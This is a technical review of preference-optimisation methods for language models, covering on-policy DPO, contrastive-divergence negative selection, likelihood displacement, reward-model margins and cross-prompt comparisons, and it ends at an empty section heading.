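| Steps between updates | Maths (MATH500 accuracy) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2 win rate, GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| No updates (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% |
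| 100 | 58.9% | too unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 62.8% |

It was important to refresh the samples sometimes, especially for chat, but not at every step. On maths, samples up to 100 steps old did as well as new ones. But refreshing less often mainly saves computing time. In the chat experiment, a pass through the prompts took 32 steps, so even with an update every 10 steps, each prompt got new responses on every pass, and those responses needed new labels.

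An earlier paper, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), compared resampling with collecting more data. Its first round of training raised accuracy on school maths problems from 55.6 to 73.1 per cent. Doubling the data for that round gave 74.8 per cent, while a second round with new samples gave 78.0. The gains over four rounds were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. This decline is consistent with useful comparisons running out, but every round used the same prompts, so the policy may just have learned all it could from those problems.

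The effect of rejected responses may depend on whether the policy being trained wrote them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, collected responses from fully trained models, then tested at earlier checkpoints whether each part of the loss moved the model towards those responses. In DPO on fixed pairs, the chosen responses accounted for most of this movement on prompts like those in training. On related but different prompts, the rejected responses first moved the policy away from its eventual answers and later towards them. In PPO and GRPO, which learn from the policy's own samples, the negative updates worked against the positive ones without moving the policy towards a stable target of their own. Wang and colleagues think this keeps the policy exploring. Neither PPO nor GRPO uses pairs, so the result may not apply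 to on-policy DPO.

### Noise that the model makes itself

The closest contrastive theory to on-policy sampling is noise-contrastive estimation, from which InfoNCE takes its name. It fits a model p by training it to tell real data from noise with a known distribution q. For an example y, the model's probability that y is real is

h(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y))

The update adds (1 − h(y)) · ∇log p(y) for real examples and subtracts h(y) · ∇log p(y) for noise. If q is very different from p, the task soon becomes too easy and the updates vanish, as they do with easy negatives. One remedy is to use a copy of the current model as the noise source. Then h(y) is ½ everywhere, and the average update is

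½ · E_data[∇log p(y)] − ½ · E_p[∇log p(y)]

The second term is zero for any model whose probabilities add up to one, as a language model's do. Self-generated noise therefore contributes nothing on average, which leaves half the update of ordinary training on the real data.

Self-play fine-tuning, which Lyu and colleagues cite as an earlier method, comes close to this arrangement because it uses reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. On-policy preference pairs have no real data in this sense, since both responses come from the model. The rejected response contributes to the update on average only because an annotator judged it the worse of the two. If the labels were random, the chosen and rejected terms would cancel on average.

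Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, use a related theory to choose rejected responses. They start from a distribution whose normalising constant Z(x) is too expensive to compute:

p(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here r is DPO's reward, β times the log-ratio of policy to reference model, and μ is some distribution that is easy to sample from. To make a chosen response y₀ more likely, training should follow

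∇r(x, y₀) − E_p[∇r(x, y)]

The second term is an average over all possible responses. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, estimates such an average from a few samples reached by short random moves from a real example. Chen and colleagues instead draw M candidates from μ, add y₀ and give each response the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₀) + … + exp(r_M))

The weighted average of the gradients approximates the expectation E_p. The loss with this gradient is InfoNCE, and with one rejected response (M = 1) it is DPO. Rejected responses are therefore samples for estimating Z(x), and the estimate is unbiased if they come from p. This is the argument for using hard negatives, because p gives more probability to responses with high rewards under the current policy.

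Their algorithm, MC-PO, applies this to a fixed pool. Each prompt has one chosen response and several worse ones, and MC-PO picks a worse one with probability proportional to exp(r). If three candidates have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, it picks them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. The rewards change as the policy changes, and so do the picks. Someone has already ranked the chosen response above all the others, so changing the pick needs no new label. In this respect MC-PO is closer to ANCE than to on-policy sampling. But at the start of training the policy equals the reference model and all the rewards are zero, so each worse response is equally likely to be picked.

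The derivation assumes that the chosen response is a sample from the optimal policy. This matters most when a rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one. The optimal policy would produce both, so over many draws each would sometimes be the chosen one, and the increases and decreases in its probability would balance. A preference dataset has a single chosen response per prompt, so training only lowers the probability of the other good response. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the optimal policy and propose drawing the chosen response from p instead, which makes the estimate of the second term unbiased. But then the first term has the same average as the second, and the expected update is zero. In their experiments, they used the top-ranked response as the chosen one.

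The scale is also mismatched. With the reference model as μ, the distribution p is the policy itself only when β is 1. DPO usually uses a much smaller β, and fitting p to the optimal policy would then leave the trained policy too far from the reference model.

The experiments can still show whether the selection rule works. Most used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from different language models. Ordinary DPO picked the rejected response at random from the same candidates. The win rates are against GPT-4, with another language model as judge, on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts:

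| Starting model and candidates | Benchmark | DPO | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Nectar | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1% | 30.9% |
| | Arena-Hard | 42.0% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Nectar | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| | Arena-Hard | 60.3% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, own samples | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2% | 66.9% |
| | Arena-Hard | 75.9% | 76.7% |

The largest gains, on Mistral, are the least certain, because DPO's results there had standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points across the three runs. The Llama gains on Nectar are smaller but steadier. When the candidates were the model's own samples, the gain on Arena-Hard almost disappeared, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the samples were too similar for the choice among them to matter.

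MC-PO also gained more from extra negatives than random selection did. With three rejected responses per prompt instead of one, its AlpacaEval score rose from 35.8 to 37.4 per cent, while random selection's rose by only 0.6 points. Always picking the candidate with the lowest reward gave the worst and most erratic results. Scores also fell when Chen and colleagues removed the best-ranked candidates from the pool, so the rejected responses had to be good as well as likely.

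Similar wording alone did not help. In a last test, each pool also included a copy of the chosen response with two of its tokens swapped. DPO scored 1.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 when it always used this copy as the rejected response, compared with 23.6 per cent for random selection from the same pool and 29.0 per cent for MC-PO.

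## What training against a close rejected response does to the policy

DPO did very badly when the rejected response was a copy of the chosen one with two tokens swapped. Contrastive learning has no real counterpart to this failure. When an encoder moves a fox away from a cat, the fox just ends up elsewhere in the embedding space. A policy's probabilities have to add up to one, so whatever training takes from one response must go to others, and the preference pair doesn't specify which. (InfoNCE's fractions also add up to one, but nobody uses them to generate anything.)

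### An update that fixes only a difference

Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of log π(y⁺|x) and log π(y⁻|x), the directions in which the policy's parameters must move to make the chosen and rejected responses more likely. The reference model doesn't change, so it drops out of the derivative, and one step of DPO with learning rate η changes the parameters by

ηw(g⁺ − g⁻), with w = βσ(−m)

For a small step, the log-probability of any response changes by the dot product of this vector with the response's own gradient:

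- chosen: ηw(|g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻)
- rejected: ηw(g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²)
- chosen minus rejected: ηw|g⁺ − g⁻|²

The last quantity is never negative, so the margin grows or stays the same. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever g⁺·g⁻ is larger than |g⁺|². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is long enough.

The loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely. If both responses start with a log-probability of −100 and β is 0.1, moving the chosen response to −90 and leaving the rejected one at −100 gives a predicted margin of 1. Moving them to −110 and −120 gives the same margin, but makes the chosen response less likely. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They also point out that the gradient's weight fades once the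 margin is large, whatever the two probabilities are, so training then does little to raise the chosen response's probability again. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both log-probabilities falling in a small model, Pythia-410M, while the gap between them widens.

### A policy with three responses

A simple example is a policy that can give only three responses: A, the chosen response; B, the rejected one; and C, an unrelated response that is not part of any comparison. Each response has two fixed features, and its score is the dot product of these features with a trainable vector h. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

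| Response | Features | Probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | −0.0075η |
| B (rejected) | (1.2, −0.1) | 0.45 | −0.0575η |
| C (unrelated) | (0, 1) | 0.10 | +0.2925η |

The last column shows the effect of one small DPO step, where η now includes the pair's weight. The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to h is its features minus the policy's average features, and that average is (0.99, 0.055). The average cancels when we subtract B's gradient from A's, so the step moves h in the direction A − B = (−0.2, 0.1). A's log-probability changes by η times (0.01, −0.055)·(−0.2, 0.1), which is −0.0075η.

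The update increases the margin between the preferred response A and the rejected response B by 0.05η, but it lowers A's probability and raises that of a third response, C. B has more of A's main feature than A does, so increasing the margin reduces the policy's preference for that feature and moves it away from both responses.

The direction stays the same however long training continues. By the time the policy is 2.7 times as likely to give A as B, it gives C more than 98 per cent of the time and A about 1 per cent. With β at 0.1, the predicted margin m is then only 0.1 and σ(−m) has fallen from 0.50 to 0.48, so DPO would still weight this pair almost as heavily as at the start.

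By the same calculation, when C is the rejected response, A gains 0.065η, B gains 0.365η, and C loses 1.935η. Training against a distant rejected response therefore raises the chosen response and anything that resembles it.

### Likelihood displacement

Chosen responses can become less likely during DPO. Several research groups had seen this before *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it likelihood displacement and studied its causes. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, such as rewordings, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

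Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, to be answered in one token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
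| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

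When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability shifted to other spellings of the chosen answer, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it shifted to the opposite answer. Earlier papers had attributed the effect to long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the initial fine-tuning, but here a single pair of one-token responses was enough to cause it, and models without the initial fine-tuning behaved similarly.

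For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues derive the same calculation as in the three-response example, plus a term for training the features themselves. This term always raises the chosen token's probability and can outweigh the fall from the rest of the calculation. They prove that the chosen token can't lose probability if the hidden vector h is fixed and only the features are trained, so displacement depends on changes in h. Their formula may also explain why "Yes" can gain probability from training to prefer "No" over "Never". Subtracting the features of "Never" from those of "No" removes much of what the two have in common, and the remainder may match "Yes" better than it matches "No".

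For longer responses, they add up the hidden vectors that the model computes before each token. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums for the chosen and rejected responses, their similarity measure is

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) has the same form as the condition under which the chosen response's probability falls, but with hidden vectors in place of gradients. The derivation drops some coefficients that depend on the model's predictions and were found to be mostly positive in practice.

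To test the measure, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each. The probability of the chosen responses fell most in the groups with the highest scores and rose in those with the lowest. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other nor the similarity of the final hidden vectors predicted the fall. So a developer can't reliably spot the harmful pairs by looking for similar wording or by comparing final embeddings, as one would for hard negatives. CHES tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because almost all hidden vectors have positive dot products with one another. The researchers therefore used a length-adjusted version to filter data.

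The harmful case came from safety training on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model generated two responses to each unsafe prompt, and refusals were preferred to answers that complied. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70 per cent of prompts both responses were refusals, and a small ranking model chose which one to prefer. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

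Label errors don't explain this drop, because choosing the preferred response at random from two of the same type gave similar results. Training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers also caused the drop. Using the models' own samples as the responses didn't help.

Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement usually does this much damage. DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable and much of the displaced probability may go to good ones. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at maths and reasoning.

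### Unlikely rejected responses

Rejected responses can also cause trouble when they are nothing like what the policy would write. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, consider what happens when training lowers the probability of one option in a softmax. A gradient step raises the score of every other option in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely option gains most. Suppose four options have probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last. The new probabilities are about 80, 14, 6 and 0.2 per cent. The rejected option lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely option gained about ten, mostly from the two options that nobody had rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

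In one study, researchers used DPO to train models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and rewordings of both all became less likely during training. Probability shifted to the tokens that were already most likely. Summed over the positions in the chosen response, the log-probability of the model's most likely next token rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training. Preferences did generalise to some extent, since rewordings of chosen responses fell in probability more slowly than rewordings of rejected ones.

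In contrastive learning, an easy negative has almost no effect because the loss gives it almost no weight. DPO's weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so even a rejected response that the policy would almost never write starts with a weight of 0.50. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to such easy negatives and argues that DPO's weighting often doesn't shrink their gradients enough.

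But squeezing can't be the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO also raises the chosen response in the same step. In the four-option example, this would cancel the changes to the other options' scores, so only the chosen score would rise and only the rejected one would fall. The cancellation is less exact for long responses, because once two answers diverge, their later tokens follow different text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated for long responses. Their account predicts less squeezing from the policy's own samples, because they are more likely, but the refusal experiment shows that such samples can still be too similar to each other.

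Wang and colleagues object more generally that the effect of a single step may not last, because the chosen and rejected parts of the loss interact throughout training. They tested this by removing each part when it was moving the policy away from its eventual answers, which was early in training for the rejected part and later for the chosen part. Both removals lowered the win rate, so an update that looks counterproductive at one step can still help overall. They then gradually shifted the weight from chosen to rejected responses, which beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval for three models. This schedule can end by training only against rejected responses, the opposite of what one would do based on a simple reading of displacement. It also adds two settings to tune.

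### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy adds a supervised term, −λ log π(y⁺|x), to the loss. This term, the usual loss for training a model to imitate an answer, adds ηλ|g⁺|² to the change in the chosen response's log-probability. In the three-response example, λ must be more than 2.4 times the pair's weight w to keep A from falling. On the refusal data, the term prevented the drop in refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a similar term and also found that chosen responses held up well, but it had no run without the term for comparison.

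Adding the supervised term to DPO can substantially lower alignment scores on general data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and reported two alignment scores for each method. Plain DPO got 9.37 and 16.77, while DPO with the supervised term got 4.25 and 8.45. This may be because the term makes the policy imitate the chosen response even when both responses are mediocre. The result comes from one model and one dataset, and the scores might have dropped less with a smaller λ.

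Developers can also remove the pairs that cause displacement. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate more than it did with the supervised term. Most of the remaining pairs compared a refusal with a compliant answer. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Scoring the pairs takes one pass through the data, but the filtering discarded at least 85 per cent of the comparisons, and they didn't test whether it helps with general instructions. Such filtering is nearly the reverse of hard-negative mining, since it discards the pairs whose two responses the model represents most similarly.

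SLiC, an alternative to DPO, limits how far the probabilities can move by stopping training on a pair once the gap between its log-probabilities reaches a set value. This keeps the rejected response's probability from falling indefinitely but doesn't determine which responses gain the probability it loses. In the three-response example, a limit of 1 would stop training only after C's probability had reached 98 per cent.

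*ACPO* (2026) instead constrains the two responses differently to protect the chosen one. In its tests on models that handle images and text, ordinary DPO ended with a reward of about +2 for chosen responses and −25 for rejected ones, so nearly all of the margin came from pushing rejected responses down. The chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, but less likely than earlier in training. ACPO kept the reward for chosen responses higher, with a slightly larger margin. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model.

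Adding an anchor has a similar purpose. Cal-DPO calibrates the rewards so that the chosen response's reward doesn't decline, but in the UltraFeedback comparison it scored only 4.56 and 7.45, about as low as DPO with the supervised term. Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, adds one imaginary response that stands for everything outside the dataset. Any particular long answer is extremely unlikely, so the imaginary response has a probability close to 1 both before and after training and gives the chosen and rejected responses a fixed point of comparison. With one pair per prompt, the optimal policy raises the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference model, more than any other response's. Since the probabilities must still add up to one, the chosen response must become more likely than it was before training.

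Guo and colleagues report that PRO's results are comparable to or better than DPO's. But their proof assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response, and the problem in the three-response example arises because the responses share features. PRO also controls only the total probability of the responses outside the dataset, so a harmful one could still become more likely while harmless ones become less likely.

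Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts lowering their probability. Against a model trained the usual way, the resulting model won 47 per cent of comparisons before DPO and 69 per cent after four passes of DPO, with ChatGPT as judge. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47 and 60 per cent. But the model first learns to write the rejected answers, which seems unwise if they are dangerous. The method also targets squeezing, so it may not help when the two responses are nearly identical refusals.

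### The same pair in a reward model

A separate reward model can learn from a close pair without making the chosen response less likely, because its scores don't have to sum to a fixed total. If two refusals both start with a score of 4 and training moves them to 3 and 2.5, the model now ranks the first higher, and the score of a harmful answer doesn't have to rise. Lowering all scores for a prompt by the same amount doesn't affect the later reinforcement learning, which depends only on the differences between them.

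The reward model can still score other responses wrongly. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the two features in the three-response example. Training on A over B then changes A's score by −0.2η, B's by −0.25η and C's by +0.1η. A policy optimised thoroughly against these scores would also shift towards C, as we should expect, since DPO comes from the same reward-maximisation problem.

Unlike DPO, training the reward model doesn't change the policy, so a developer has a chance to correct the mistake before it affects what the chatbot writes. At equal weight, one comparison of A over C raises A's score relative to C's by 2η, which offsets more than six comparisons of A over B. DPO could use the same extra pair, but with a fixed dataset, someone would have to anticipate that C was about to become common. During reinforcement learning, the policy produces C itself and the reward model scores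 it. A low score reduces C's probability, whereas DPO on fixed pairs can't respond this way to a response that isn't in the data.

This protection depends on how accurately the reward model scores new responses. Razin and colleagues tested only direct methods on their refusal pairs, so we don't know how a reward model trained on the same data would have done. Still, a close pair with a reliable label can reasonably go into a reward model's training set alongside pairs that differ more, even if its CHES score is high enough to make it a bad choice for DPO.

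## Learning a scalar reward instead of an embedding

The losses of a reward model and an encoder both depend only on differences between scores, but an encoder can produce those differences in many dimensions, while a reward model has to place every answer on a single line. Suppose three answers about the wine stain have true rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. If training raises the second until it is 3 units above the first, the model scores that mediocre answer above the best one.

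Embeddings and rewards are also used differently. A classifier that uses an encoder's embeddings can ignore the dimensions it doesn't need. A policy is trained to get high scores, and it can write responses unlike any in the preference data. If the reward model wrongly gives some of those responses very high scores, the policy may learn to write them.

How accurate the scores have to be depends on how the developer uses them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that ranking the responses correctly is often enough. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Changing the scores doesn't change the pick as long as their order stays the same.

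Training a policy takes more than a ranking of responses, because a policy samples its responses and must weigh good outcomes against bad ones. Suppose one policy always gives a plain answer with a reward of 1. Another gives an excellent answer, with a reward of 2, nine times in ten, and otherwise recommends something that ruins the carpet. If the ruinous answer has a reward of −5, the second policy averages 1.3 and is better. If it has a reward of −20, the second policy averages −0.2 and the first is better. The ranking of the three answers is the same in both cases. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about choosing between a safe action and a risky one.

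### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine their scores only up to a constant, which can differ for each prompt. For example, adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question about wine stains changes none of the comparisons between them. This is also why Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, cancels in DPO. The unknown constant doesn't matter if the reward model only ranks answers to the same prompt, but an answer about wine stains that scores 7 isn't necessarily better than an answer about taxes that scores 5.

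Adding a constant to all of an anchor's scores also leaves the InfoNCE loss unchanged, since the constant cancels in the fraction. But cosine similarity limits this freedom, because every text has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself.

The scale of the rewards is also a convention because, as Sun and colleagues note, the rewards can absorb the amount of noise in people's choices. A reward gap therefore measures how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much the choice matters. Suppose 95 per cent of annotators prefer an answer without typing errors to one with them, while only 60 per cent prefer the safer of two cleaning products, because the others don't notice the danger. The fitted gaps are 2.94 and 0.41, so in reinforcement learning, removing the typing errors raises the reward about seven times as much as choosing the safer product.

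Even the relative size of two gaps depends on the assumed shape of the errors. The Thurstone model assumes normally distributed errors where Bradley-Terry assumes Gumbel ones, and the same votes then give different gaps:

| Share who prefer the better response | Bradley-Terry gap | Thurstone gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 |

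Bradley-Terry and Thurstone use different units, so only the ratios within each column can be compared between them. The largest gap is 17 times the smallest under Bradley-Terry but 12 times under Thurstone. The models differ most on near-unanimous pairs, where distinguishing 99 from 99.9 per cent agreement takes a great many votes.

### Why the target gap is finite

Once a developer has settled on the Bradley-Terry model, the votes on a pair do determine its gap. If a share p of people prefer one response and the reward model gives it a margin of m, the average loss is

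−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The derivative of this is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(m) = p, or

m = log [p / (1 − p)]

When 60 per cent of judges prefer one response, the best margin between the two scores is log 1.5, or 0.41. The average loss at that margin is 0.673, compared with 0.693 when the model gives both responses the same score. A margin of 3 gives a loss of 1.25, so separating this pair widely is much worse than not separating it at all.

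A hard negative has no such limit if its label is certain. The loss keeps falling as the encoder moves the fox away from the cat, until cosine similarity reaches the end of its range. (InfoNCE can also have a finite optimum, when an item is sometimes a positive and sometimes a negative for similar anchors. But contrastive researchers usually treat those cases as false negatives and try to remove them.)

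Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it would if everyone agreed. Only similar pairs with the opposite label can keep the margin small. A network that memorises individual pairs will therefore make margins too large, and the error is greatest where preferences are almost evenly split, because the correct margins there are small.

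### Long distances from short comparisons

A reward model trained only on close pairs has to estimate large differences by adding up small ones. Suppose twelve steps of 0.2 lead from a poor answer to an excellent one, for a total gap of 2.4. With 100 votes on each step, the standard error of each estimated step is about 0.2. These errors accumulate along the chain, so the standard error of the total is about 0.70. If the same 1,200 people compare the poor and excellent answers directly, the standard error is 0.10. The chain would need about 44 times as many votes to be equally precise. The ratio is the same for learning the value of a single feature from gaps of 0.2 instead of 2.4.

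Consistent errors accumulate faster than random ones. If annotators add 0.1 to whichever answer is longer, however small the difference in length, and the better answer is always longer, the chain overstates the total gap by 1.2, while the direct comparison overstates it by 0.1.

If annotators compare good answers only with good ones and terrible answers only with terrible ones, no chain of comparisons links the two groups, so the votes don't determine how far apart their rewards are. Adding a constant to every reward in one group doesn't change the predicted votes. The same is true of adding a constant to every reward for one prompt.

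Ordinary preference data has this problem in an extreme form, because most responses appear in only one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, where 1.7 million votes ranked 130 chatbots. The number of random comparisons needed to estimate N unrelated scores grows at least as fast as N log N. For 100,000 responses, N log N is over a million, ignoring constant factors, while a dataset that uses each response once has 50,000 comparisons. Reward models still work because they predict scores from features that many responses share. The accuracy of the predicted differences between distant responses then depends on how well the model generalises from its training pairs.

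Sun and colleagues' theory also gives a reason to avoid very wide reward gaps. Their bound on the error in an estimated gap is inversely proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred. Changing that probability from 60 to 59.9 per cent changes the gap by only 0.004, but changing it from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent changes it by 0.7. They conclude that the compared responses should be fairly close in reward, which is compatible with the earlier result that a gap of around 2.4 is most informative about a single feature.

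### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer a response, which gives the model direct evidence about how far apart the rewards should be. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it added a target margin to the reward model's loss, like the γ in γ-PO, but used a larger margin when annotators had stated a stronger preference. This improved the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model, mainly on pairs whose responses differed clearly.

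Adding a margin changes the reward gap that minimizes the loss. With a fixed γ of 1, the best gap rises from 0.41 to 0.73 for a pair with 60 per cent agreement and from 2.20 to 3.10 for a pair with 90 per cent agreement, so the gaps no longer equal the log-odds of the votes. A margin that depends on the rating widens the gap for strong preferences and barely changes it for slight ones, which is roughly the reverse of what a developer would do to separate hard negatives.

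Stated ratings are noisy, and one person's "slightly better" may be another's "better". Kaufmann and colleagues therefore use only the order of the strengths, within groups where they should be comparable, such as the pairs judged by one annotator. For two comparisons with predicted margins d₁ and d₂, the first of them stronger, ResponseRank maximises

[exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1)] · [exp(d₂) / (exp(d₂) + 1)]

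The second fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability σ(d₂). The first has the form of InfoNCE, but its candidates are whole comparisons, plus a fixed comparison with a margin of zero. Ranking comparisons can reveal preferences that nobody stated. For example, if people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B must be better than C.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three measures of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models:

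- Ranking pairs by how many annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points over the ordinary loss. It matched the ordinary loss's final accuracy with about 30 per cent fewer pairs.
- Stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response time did not help, although people often decide faster when they have a strong preference.

The annotators also had to rate strength, fill in categories and justify their choices, which may have hidden any useful pattern in their response times. Still, the result makes Xing's suggestion to record response times look less promising for long texts than for tilted bars.

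Agreement worked best, as expected, since Bradley-Terry gaps are supposed to reflect it. But measuring it takes several votes per pair, and a developer who has them could instead include every vote in the ordinary loss. The main comparison did not test this. On MultiPref's own test pairs, even random strength rankings beat the ordinary loss after the same number of passes through the data, so part of the gain there probably came from the ranking loss limiting overfitting.

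Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. Their loss for DPO is

−log σ(m_strong − m_weak)

where m_weak is the policy's current margin on the weaker pair. Training treats it as a fixed number, because otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by getting the weaker pair wrong. Only the stronger pair in each comparison therefore contributes a gradient.

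This makes the choice of comparisons important. If a program matches pairs at random, a pair at the 90th percentile of strength is the stronger one nine times as often as a pair at the 10th, so training concentrates on strong preferences. Chittepu and colleagues compared this with a version that uses each pair equally often as the stronger one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, and a larger reward model judged its responses:

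| Training method | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| DPO with rated margins | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Preferences over preferences, equal use | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Preferences over preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Using every pair equally often gave much better accuracy than random matching but worse responses. The resulting policy ranked more weak pairs correctly but fewer strong ones, and its margins had a weaker linear correlation with the rated margins (0.24, compared with 0.36). Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted noisy weak preferences. That can't fully explain the result, since ordinary DPO also uses every pair equally often and was 9 points less accurate. Still, the results show that a policy can rank more pairs correctly and write worse answers.

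Random matching was about a point better than DPO with rated margins, which is within the experiment's error. The advantage grew to 5 points when GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences in a sample of 5,000 pairs. Language models supplied the labels in both experiments, so it is still unclear whether people can reliably judge the relative strength of two preferences.

### Comparisons across prompts

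In SimCLR, the negatives for one photograph are crops of the other photographs in the batch, and each crop is also a positive for its own photograph. These overlapping comparisons relate all the photographs in the batch to one another. Preference data usually compares two responses to the same prompt, so it determines the reward only up to an additive constant that can differ for each prompt.

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both answers in a pair to come from the same prompt. Some pairs in the experiments on D-optimal selection combined answers to different prompts. If the average reward varies between prompts, such pairs have wider reward gaps on average. For example, if rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and the prompts' averages also have a standard deviation of 1, comparing across prompts raises the average gap from 1.13 to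 1.60 and lowers the share of flipped labels from 27 to 22 per cent. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing across prompts improves label quality, or at least doesn't worsen it, whenever the rewards within each prompt follow the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

Their experiments used the same three language models and kinds of prompt as the experiments on D-optimal selection. An existing reward model again supplied the labels, 40,000 noisy ones per run. The trained reward models then picked the best of 500 responses, and the existing model scored the picks. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons generally picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons.

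To find out why, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt and paired either the middle two or the best and worst. Comparing across prompts helped a lot with the middle pairs, where same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, but made little difference with the best and worst. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt were, on average, about as close in reward as the middle pairs, so the problem may be common in practice.

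But part of the wider gap comes from the prompts. If an answer about carpets scores higher than an answer about taxes because carpet questions are easier, the comparison is weak evidence of which carpet answer is best. The method helps only if enough of the gap comes from features that also distinguish answers to the same prompt, such as accuracy or clarity.

Comparing answers to different prompts was also unusually easy for the simulated annotator, because it scores every answer on one scale. If its training data contained only same-prompt pairs, the offsets between prompts in its scores are partly arbitrary, and the new reward model learned to copy them. People would have to decide whether good advice about carpets is better than adequate advice about taxes. They might disagree about this more than they do about two carpet answers, in which case the noise would rise along with the gap.

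### Optimising against a noisy reward

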